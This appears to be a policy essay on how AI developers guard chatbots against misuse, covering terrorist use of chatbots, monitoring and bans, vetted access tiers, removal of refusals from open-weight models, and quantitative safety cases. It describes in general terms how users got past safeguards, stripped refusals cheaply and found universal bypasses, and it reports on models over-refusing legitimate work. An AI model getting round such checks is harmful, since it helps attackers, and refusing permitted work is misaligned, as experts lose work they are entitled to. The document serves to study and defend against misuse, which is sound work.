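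Interviews can uncover other cases. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions had used AI for weapons support and tactical planning, far more systematically than earlier research had suggested. The study, published in July 2026, describes members using AI at every stage of a mission, from preparation to later review, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Some members used several accounts. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards" and that the groups had specialised units and training for AI.

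The interviewees were last involved in 2024, so their evidence concerns much older chatbots and safeguards. They may also have misremembered or exaggerated, and they could not know how their attacks would have gone without AI. The study is good evidence that such groups used chatbots despite the safeguards, but it only weakly indicates how much difference this made.

A company could estimate its detection rate by having testers behave like dangerous users on ordinary accounts, without telling the reviewers. The GAO ran a similar but very small test, and one company suspended the GAO's account after the test ended.

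### One dangerous user in a million

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Suppose also that an automated detector catches 90 per cent of these 100 people and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users will be dangerous.

Human reviewers can improve on this. At 15 minutes each, reading all the flagged accounts would take about 2,500 hours, which a large company can easily staff. Suppose the reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous users and clear 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

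| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the automated flag | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 72 | about 100 | 42% |

If the company reported everyone who remained, the police would receive 72 correct reports and about 100 wrong ones, and would hear nothing about 28 dangerous people. With a lower threshold, the company would report more of the 28, but the police would also visit the homes of more people who had done nothing. A wrongful ban does less damage than a wrongful police visit, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a ban than for a report.

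This arithmetic is a good reason not to send every automated flag to the police, but a weaker reason for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, which human reviewers had already examined and judged serious enough to ban. Even so, people who write at length about violence but never commit it probably far outnumber those who commit it, and reviewers may be much worse at telling the two groups apart than the invented figures assume.

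The false alarms also reduce privacy. In the example, company staff read the conversations of 10,000 harmless people, perhaps including novelists, researchers and people in distress. A refusal doesn't require anyone to read or keep a conversation. Records kept for monitoring can also reach many more people. In December, a Californian judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chats, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had asked to keep them sealed, partly for privacy.

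People who know that staff may read their chats might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. That would remove both a warning sign and the chatbot's chance to recommend professional help.

### What people do after a refusal

A refusal can make monitoring more accurate because people respond to it differently. People who asked out of curiosity will often drop the subject, while those who need the answer are more likely to reword the request, give a different purpose or ask again the next day. Each new attempt adds to the evidence of intent, and contradictions between the stated purposes can be especially revealing.

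Suppose the chatbot refused all 90 dangerous and 10,000 harmless users whom the detector flagged. If 60 per cent of the dangerous users kept trying and only 3 per cent of the harmless ones did, the persistent group would contain 54 dangerous people and 300 harmless ones. The share who are dangerous would rise from 0.9 to 15 per cent without any human review.

Persistence after a refusal is a weaker warning sign when the model refuses too many legitimate requests. A toxicologist who gets a refusal will also reword the question, because they still need the answer. If 20 per cent of harmless users keep trying, there are 2,000 of them in the persistent group, and only 2.6 per cent of that group is dangerous. Reducing over-refusal therefore makes persistence a better warning sign. Monitoring for persistence will still miss people who word their first request well enough to get an answer, as experts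 often can.

Van Rootselaar's 1,800 refusals would have been an exceptionally strong signal of this kind. Some of her conversations took place after ChatGPT updates in autumn 2025, months after OpenAI banned her first account. A system that counted refusals might have flagged the later account even without linking it to the first.

The refusals may also have driven her away from ChatGPT. OpenAI says that after a series of safe but limited answers, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI cites this as evidence that its safeguards worked. They may have worked on ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not see anything she asked another chatbot.

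### Delay, new accounts and other chatbots

Monitoring does little to stop someone who needs only one answer, because they can copy it long before a reviewer sees the account. It works better against long projects. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of catching an account in any given week, a dangerous user has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection for one week, but only about a 6 per cent chance (0.9²⁶) of avoiding it for six months.

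That calculation assumes a ban is final. If the person has one spare account that the company can't link to the first, and the weekly chance of detection is the same for both, the chance of keeping access for six months rises to 25 per cent. A ban only interrupts someone with an unlimited supply of accounts. In laboratory tests, even a monitor that compared conversations across accounts missed a third of the attacks.

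Companies do sometimes link accounts. Anthropic connected nine to a Russian group that was writing software for attack drones, although eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. A user working through someone else's account is harder to find. The same report describes criminals who stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. DW's coverage of extremists' use of chatbots also mentions shared ChatGPT subscriptions. Refusals and classifiers still apply to new, stolen or shared accounts, because they respond to the text and don't need an account history.

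A company can monitor and ban users only on its own services. Anthropic says that when it found weapons developers working on several platforms, it told the other companies so that they could act as well. Such sharing makes bans more effective, but it also makes mistakes more serious, because a harmless user whom one company wrongly bans may be unable to switch to another company's chatbot. Sharing also doesn't stop people from using models that run on their own computers. One Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's report was already using such a model alongside Claude when Anthropic banned the accounts.

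## Limiting who can use a model, and models anyone can download

Unlike a ban, which takes effect only after someone has used a model, an access limit applies before the first question. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Any paying customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations that work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as "the same underlying model". They cost the same, so customers can't get around the restrictions by paying more.

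Fable has stricter classifiers than Mythos, and a weaker model answers the questions they flag. That model is usually Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Most customers lose little from this, though a virologist would notice a much larger difference. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

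Some customers get the stronger model's results but can't ask it questions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a company's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model behind the tool how to exploit those flaws.

### What applicants have to show

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that loosen safeguards for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

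| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| Individuals | lowest tier only | can apply for Blue |
| Checks | identity, employer, description of the work | identity check; separate process for organisations |
| Account security | requirements rise with the tier | physical security key for individuals |
| Still blocked | anything against the usage policy | the same, plus some risky or ambiguous requests |

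Anthropic's customers can use Claude to find and fix flaws in their own code without approval. Approval mainly unlocks work that the classifiers may otherwise interrupt, such as analysing malicious software or checking whether someone could exploit a flaw. Some requests stay blocked for nearly everyone. For example, the standard application does not unlock writing ransomware, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier description of the rules for its Opus and Sonnet models.

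OpenAI also varies the safeguards by model. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but needs Red approval to get fewer from the Astra model. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval and accepts connections only from approved internet addresses.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how many people should have access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to approve thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The two approaches have since become more alike. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also now accepts individual applicants for its lowest tier.

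### How vetting fails

An identity check shows who opened an account but not who is using it now, so individual Daybreak users need a physical security key that nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check.

Programs often log in with an access key, a string of characters that a thief can copy. In the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme, these keys expire after seven days, and customers must stop using them by 15 December. The criminals in Anthropic's September threat report used a stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that time by at least two-thirds, unless they could also steal the replacement.

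Vetting does even less to stop insiders, because a bank employee who plans to rob the bank can truthfully give their name, employer and job. Approved organisations might also pass on what they get. Anthropic requires these organisations to get separate approval before using their access to serve clients. The clients may receive finished work, such as a report, but may not prompt the model.

Companies also approve people they shouldn't. OpenAI says that it fixed a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It calls the fault its own error but doesn't say how many accounts were affected, and the fault may not have let through anyone dangerous. Applicants may also lie. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips describes users who got around Anthropic's regional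 restrictions and disguised the purpose of their biological research. They evaded controls on ordinary accounts, but they could also try to deceive a reviewer.

The risk of at least one failure grows quickly with the number of users. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of misusing an account or losing it to a thief. With 40 users, the chance of at least one misuse or theft in a year is about 4 per cent. With 5,000 users, it is over 99 per cent. The risk for a programme limited to 40 organisations may be closer to the second figure, because each organisation can have hundreds of staff.

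A company that admits thousands of people should therefore expect some failures and watch approved accounts closely. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It also restricts its verification programme on Amazon's Bedrock service, which does not yet let human reviewers examine automated flags.

### Experts whose requests the model refuses

Without a vetting programme, a strict safeguard stops experts along with everyone else. According to a 2026 report, for example, Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose job includes studying dangerous diseases. A refusal that delays work on an outbreak can lead to deaths.

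Better classifiers can't fully solve this, because some legitimate research closely resembles the work that classifiers are supposed to stop. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Access limits can make strict refusals more tolerable by giving these experts another way to get an answer. In the earlier example, refusing a question turned away 999 honest people to stop one who meant harm. If 700 of the 999 can prove where they work and use a vetted account, the same refusal turns away only 299. The person who means harm would have to pass the vetting or bypass the safeguards to get an answer. Without such a programme, a company would be under more pressure to loosen the refusal for all 1,000.

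Blocking a subject for everyone except approved experts works only if those experts can get access when they need it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a later stage, when biologists and chemists still had to use the weaker Opus models and the first participants had only just joined a programme for Mythos. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2. The experts' wait for access was a real drawback of the June launch, although delaying the launch would have kept the model from everyone else.

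### Refusing by content instead of purpose

Some over-refusal happens because a legitimate request sounds suspicious. The proposal by Linder and colleagues to ignore a request's stated purpose would reduce this in cybersecurity. Their framework rates five properties of the request:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the task requires
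- how much the answer could help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A developer then turns the ratings into rules. The strictest example policy in the paper allows a request only if the possible harm is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate. More permissive policies use all five ratings.

In two of Linder and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make software start automatically, in one case on Windows and in the other on a type of network device. Both requests fall into the same category in three widely used descriptions of cyberattacks. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low in risk and quite common among legitimate users. They consider the other riskier and more unusual, partly because intruders on such devices are harder to detect. A model that refused both because they resemble the same stage of an attack would annoy many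 Windows administrators for little gain in safety.

Under this system, claiming a job title would not help a user, whether or not the claim was true. But the ratings come from experts, who sometimes disagreed about them. Linder and colleagues say it is highly subjective to judge how often legitimate users make a request. A chatbot would also need an automatic way to produce the ratings, which they have not built.

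Judging content also can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who needs exactly the same thing. The proposal therefore works best alongside access limits. Linder and colleagues suggest applying more permissive rules to users who have passed stricter identity checks. The company would then rely on a purpose it has checked instead of one the user typed.

### Small laboratories and foreign researchers

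In the example above, the 299 honest people without a vetted account are more likely than those with one to be students, freelancers, staff of small companies, or people in countries where the company can't easily check an employer.

The published rules partly support this worry. Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier. When assessing an organisation, it considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It reviews applicants for the top tier with the US government. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. One Anthropic scheme that gives scientists subscriptions and credits requires applicants to lead research at an academic or non-profit institution. When Mythos 5 returned after the American export controls in June, access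 resumed for a set of US organisations.

There are good reasons for some of these rules. A government could force a laboratory to share its account, and a company in San Francisco may be unable to tell a real foreign institute from a front. But an applicant can be hard to verify without being dangerous. Hackers won't apply for access, and a hospital in a poor country may need help against them more than a large American bank does.

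Tools that return only results could help such a hospital without giving it direct access to the model. Researchers who need to explore an open question would gain less from these tools. Companies could help them by accepting references from local universities, giving reasons for rejections and letting someone outside the original review hear appeals. These changes would cost money and let through a few more bad applicants, but they would make strict refusals easier to defend.

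### When the developer gives up control

None of these access limits work on an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't see their questions, close their accounts or take the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that motivated people can remove the safeguards much more easily than on a closed model, although many users will lack the skill or the desire.

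A skilled person needs to alter a model only once and can then share the copy. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot study of terrorist misuse that found almost no guardrails on such altered models.

A downloaded model also runs without classifiers unless someone chooses to add them. Closed models depend heavily on classifiers in cybersecurity. *CyberDualEval* (2026) recorded 5,614 refusals for closed models, of which 5,586 (99.5 per cent) came from filters and switches to weaker models rather than from the models themselves. In one comparison, three open-weight models scored between 59 and 64 per cent on a measure of success at risky tasks, while five of the seven closed models completed none. The open-weight models also scored highest on legitimate security work in that comparison, which suggests that the closed models' filters stopped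 useful work as well.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running them on their own computers. The host can add filters, keep records and ban users, so some control is still possible. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can look for another host, and a well-funded group can buy its own hardware.

### The safety gap

Tests of an open-weight model with its refusals intact reveal little about what people could do with an altered copy. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured models before and after removing the refusals. They combined two results:

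effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that a model answers correctly. Models rarely refuse these questions because most are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. The safety gap is the increase in accuracy multiplied by compliance once the refusals are removed.

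Accuracy on biology rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85 per cent for the largest, with 405 billion. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent, while accuracy barely changed.

To see why the gap grows with size, suppose compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent for both models. The small model's score rises from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large one's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe before the change, but the gap is about 0.77 for the large model and 0.50 for the small one. A developer who tests only the original models would miss most of the added risk from releasing a larger one. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the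 Chinese company Alibaba.

These numbers may understate the growth. Corrected for lucky guesses, the small model's score is about 40 per cent and the large model's is 80 per cent.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying accuracy by compliance gives only a rough estimate. Accuracy is measured on one set of questions and compliance on another, so a model could answer the first set well but give useless replies to the second. The study also used only two families of models, both now old. Like the jailbreak tax, the safety gap does not measure uplift.

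One method of removing refusals lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other had little effect on quality, so a determined misuser could choose that one.

### How much ability survives in newer models

Refusals are still cheap to remove. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports an experiment from April 2026 in which researchers spent about $500 altering Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100 to 5 per cent.

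Developers might instead try to make a trained model forget what it knows, so that removing the refusals would reveal nothing. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested this with harmless knowledge and skills, such as geography and the programming language Perl. In one experiment, a model refused all 159 questions about places. But when the researchers asked it to judge lists of possible answers, it picked the right answer 91 per cent of the time when the list contained it, compared with 96 per cent for the original model.

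Changes made throughout the model to remove its skill in Perl often damaged its other programming skills too. Narrower changes removed enough of the Perl skill without that damage, but a small amount of retraining restored at least half of what the model had lost.

They also removed the refusals from five models that knew facts about film directors and had a defence designed to mislead attackers. The models still picked the right director from four options 94 to 99 per cent of the time. When they had to write the name themselves, they were right at most 46 per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 61 per cent for models without the defence. The knowledge had mostly survived, though it was harder to get out. An attacker trying to recover the facts, and not just to stop the refusals, might have done better.

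Proud and Fram conclude that removing knowledge after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". They work for Reflection, which releases open-weight models and would have benefited from the opposite result. The models in their study had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

People can misuse some capable models without altering them. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes tests by government agencies in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Forkast reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere up to about 45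 per cent.

The gap was wider on harder tasks. On 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the best comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The agencies had switched off system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so these figures compare the models' abilities and don't show what an ordinary customer could obtain.

Refusals are still worth adding to open-weight models, because casual misusers may never look for an altered copy. Reflection says its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, which means nearly one harmless request in five doesn't get a proper answer. Honest users who dislike this can switch to an altered copy, which leaves them with no safeguards.

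### A lead of a few months

Open-weight models limit what any control on a closed model can prevent, because someone who can't get help from Claude or ChatGPT can download something slightly weaker. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses general benchmark scores to put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

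Suppose again that a novice has a 10 per cent chance of success without AI and a 30 per cent chance with the best closed model, unguarded, and that progress in AI raises the second figure by one percentage point a month. An open-weight model three months behind would give the novice a 27 per cent chance, so perfect safeguards on every closed model would remove only 3 of the 20 points of uplift. With a lag of six and a half months, they would remove 6.5 points, or about a third.

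Restricting access to a model could give more protection than general benchmarks suggest. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware or a willing host, and Kimi K3's file alone takes up 1.4 terabytes. Open-weight models may also lag further behind in the skills that matter for weapons than they do on a general benchmark. But an attacker whose project takes a year can start now and switch to a better open-weight model later.

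Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare defenses. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before models with similar abilities became widely available, and reports that they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Repairing those flaws makes later models less useful to hackers, no matter who controls the models. Biological threats have fewer quick fixes, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than updating software.

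### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. The paper "Deep Ignorance" tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering text related to biological threats out of their training data. The models scored close to random guessing on tests of that knowledge but kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

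This is a much better result than Proud and Fram got by removing knowledge afterwards, and the method is one of the few safeguards that can still work after someone downloads the model. An attacker would have to find the missing material and spend more effort on training, instead of just disabling refusals.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects better against a person who relies on the model for the facts than against one who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

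Filtering training data probably suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out many papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general assistant. In cybersecurity, much of the knowledge needed to attack a program is also needed to write and repair it, so a model trained without that knowledge might be a poor programmer.

Filtering the training data also creates a permanent form of over-refusal. A vetted virologist can't unlock knowledge that the model never had, so the developer would need to train a second version for approved researchers and keep it closed. Filtering also has to be widespread to achieve much. If nine developers filter their data and a tenth releases an equally capable model without doing so, anyone looking for dangerous help will download the unfiltered model.

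## A safety case that puts numbers on several controls

A company that combines refusals, classifiers, bans and identity checks needs a way to judge how much risk remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one method for a hypothetical company.

The company wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. This threshold, T, could be a number of deaths or a sum of money. The paper suggests setting T at the risk that a less capable model would pose without any safeguards. Someone still has to decide that this lower risk is acceptable, and in the paper's example the company decides for itself.

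### The attacker and the safeguards

The calculation assumes that the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on one route to large-scale harm. It leaves out experts and well-funded groups because the company assumes, based on expert judgement, that its assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along this route. That assumption looks doubtful for the strongest models of 2026, since Anthropic found that a model also helped biologists with doctorates to plan.

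The company trains its model to refuse, runs classifiers on prompts and answers, checks identities, bans suspicious accounts and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays people who report bypasses, and buys bypasses on black markets once they are cheap enough that a novice might buy them. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on what it has found.

### Turning testers' hours into expected harm

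Experts first write a set of harmful requests that someone on this route would need answered. Paid testers try to get the answers, and the company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

Real bans would repeatedly interrupt the test, so testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever they would have been banned. A separate team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and the time this takes determines the penalty.

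The company then works out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Say a novice with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

P(success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, guarded) = P(success after *r*/*Q* days, unguarded).

A novice who would have had a 6 per cent chance of success after three months now needs three months plus the time spent on bypasses to reach the same 6 per cent. The yearly risk is

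expected harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success,

where the average takes into account how long different attackers are willing to keep going. The assistant's contribution is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, presumably a misprint, because the text defines a separate curve for no assistant.)

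As an invented example, suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Seventy per cent of attackers give up after one month, 25 per cent after four months and 5 per cent after a year, an average of 2.3 months. Each month of work raises the chance of success by half a percentage point without the assistant and by two points with an unguarded one.

| Assistant | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
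|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15% | $23m | – |
| Unguarded | 4.6% | $92m | $69m |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 2.3% | $46m | $23m |
| Safeguards quadruple the time needed | 1.15% | $23m | $0 |

If T is $30 million, safeguards that double the time are good enough. But if there are 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the assistant adds $46 million and the same safeguards are no longer good enough.

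Taken literally, the formula can also give a negative answer. Safeguards that made the work ten times slower would push the chance of success below that of people with no assistant, which would imply that releasing the product prevents attacks. A few attackers might waste months on a chatbot that keeps refusing, but most would presumably go back to other sources. A developer using this method should therefore not let the guarded curve fall below the curve for no assistant.

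### Whether testers resemble attackers

The safety case requires testers who are, on average, better than novice attackers at evading safeguards, and who have at least the same resources and strong reasons to try. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them a bonus for success and replace those who do much worse than the rest. Testers should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder gains if the model passes.

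The rules also favour the testers, who can reword requests, split them up, use other AI models and start with whichever requests look easiest. They learn their score after each submission, while a real novice may not find out that an answer was wrong until an experiment fails. The premise is fairly convincing for one novice working alone.

It is less convincing when applied to everyone who uses the product. A company might employ 50 testers while millions of people have access, and only one user has to find a bypass and post it online. Anthropic's bounty testers found no universal bypass for one of its classifier designs, but outside experts with automated tools did. Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this by letting testers search social media and black markets for other people's bypasses, but testers won't find one that a small group keeps to itself.

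Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't use illegal methods. The criminals in Anthropic's September threat report used a stolen access key, which could cut the time it takes to replace a banned account to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues would have experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods, so this part of the estimate is judged rather than measured.

### Whether fixes would come in time

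Testing continues after release. If the company forecasts that risk will exceed T, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal bypass that suddenly made the guarded assistant as helpful as an unguarded one. In the simulation, risk rose gradually because novices still had months of work to do, and it took three months to exceed T.

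The three months come from the example's own inputs, so a real company would have to redo the simulation. The month for repairs starts only when the company notices the problem. If a bypass circulates privately for ten weeks and the repair takes four, the repair comes about a week too late.

A company should expect to need this procedure, since Davies reports that the AI Security Institute's testers eventually got past every system they tried. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a company can restrict access quickly, but Anthropic acted because of export controls. A company under less pressure might hesitate to switch off its main product because of a forecast.

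Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or that can happen within days. This limitation is serious because GAO's investigators took less than 12 hours to get information they considered viable for an attack. A promise to fix the safeguards within a month would come too late to prevent that.

### The estimate of harm without safeguards

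Experts supply most of the other inputs: the number of attempts, how long attackers persist, the damage from a success and the chance of success without AI. They also use tests of the unguarded model to estimate how much it would help attackers. The method therefore includes the comparison with conventional tools that Vaccaro and colleagues find missing from most red-team reports, but its accuracy depends on the experts' guesses.

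Those guesses can be very inaccurate. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and forecasters expected 27 per cent of novices with chatbots to finish the central tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. That overestimate would have made a developer too cautious, but a guess about a newer model could easily be too low.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the number of attempts, the damage per success and the added chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of two, the $23 million in the example could be anywhere between about $3 million and $184 million. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious inputs but warn that too much caution means "crying wolf". Doubling all three inputs to be safe would put the estimate at six times the threshold, and the company might withhold a product whose real risk was acceptable.

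The model also makes six simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This leaves out the fear of a police report, which might deter some attackers from trying. Another is that attempts are independent, although a single posted bypass could help every attacker in the same month. An average over many years can look acceptable even if nearly all the harm would come in one bad year.

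The choice of baseline also needs care, because almost any new product will seem to add little if "no assistant" means the present world without that product rather than a world without AI.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right, particularly for comparing safeguards on the same model. In the example, doubling the time needed removes two-thirds of the added risk whether there are 20 attempts a year or 200. The absolute risk estimate, which determines whether the company may release the product, is much less certain.

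### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. If tests show that a model can't provide dangerous help, the developer can cite that inability and needs no safeguards against misuse. Once the model is capable enough to provide such help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work, using evidence from red-teaming.

Their stress test starts from the written argument. Testers pick an assumption it depends on, for example that classifiers detect questions about a certain step in making a weapon, and look for cases where the assumption fails. If they find any, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work. Shah and colleagues want these testers to work separately from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may share the same blind spots.

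This procedure can expose a false premise that would otherwise go unnoticed in a formula, but it doesn't quantify the remaining risk. The two approaches would work well together. A developer could calculate risk as Clymer and colleagues do, then pay another team to challenge the premises, perhaps by showing that replacing a banned account takes an hour instead of the assumed week.

### Results before and after safeguards

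To check such a calculation, an outsider needs to know what the model can do without safeguards and what people can get out of it with them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish both. In its comparison of older models, GPT-4o matched o1 on chemistry knowledge, so knowledge scores alone would have made the two look equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, far more than o1 did.

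Companies' reporting was uneven when the article appeared in early 2025. OpenAI gave both sets of results for o1. Anthropic reported only on versions of Claude that rarely refused, Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published no safety tests for its R1 model. The article also recommends that companies give government institutes access to models without safeguards, so that the institutes can check the companies' figures.

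Publishing the results without safeguards shows attackers which model is most worth the effort. They can probably guess this from ordinary benchmarks, so the harm seems small as long as companies keep the questions and the successful bypasses confidential. A bigger problem is that the results with safeguards may come only from direct requests. Comparing the two sets of results is useful for judging residual uplift only if the results with safeguards include what determined testers obtained.

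### What company frameworks require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of the remaining risk before the company releases a model that has reached certain capability levels. At the higher, "critical" levels it also requires a safety case. The evidence can include refusal rates, resistance to bypasses, past incidents and how widely the company will release the model. An internal body decides whether the risk is acceptable. According to the framework, the assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

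The framework uses two baselines. It defines dangerous uplift relative to a world without generative AI, but when deciding on release, the company may also consider whether rivals already offer similar capabilities with weaker safeguards. A model could therefore provide dangerous uplift and still be acceptable to release because a rival's safeguards are weaker. Frontier Risk's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

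Anthropic's earlier standard came close to a test of residual uplift. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools. The evaluation found no numerical thresholds for the safeguards, so Anthropic could decide what counted as highly unlikely. In the redacted public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met the standard.

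The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on risk reports and includes rules for external review. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. This is an improvement on a company assessing itself, although Anthropic still proposes the reviewers.

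### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking.

Companies that sign the code must test their safeguards more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on them. They must leave a safety margin for the ways people have already got around the safeguards and for the chance that the protection will weaken. Their report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, and state the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. For their most capable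 models, companies generally update the report every six months.

The code thus requires much of what *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommended, but companies disclose it mainly to the regulator. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code also gives some independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

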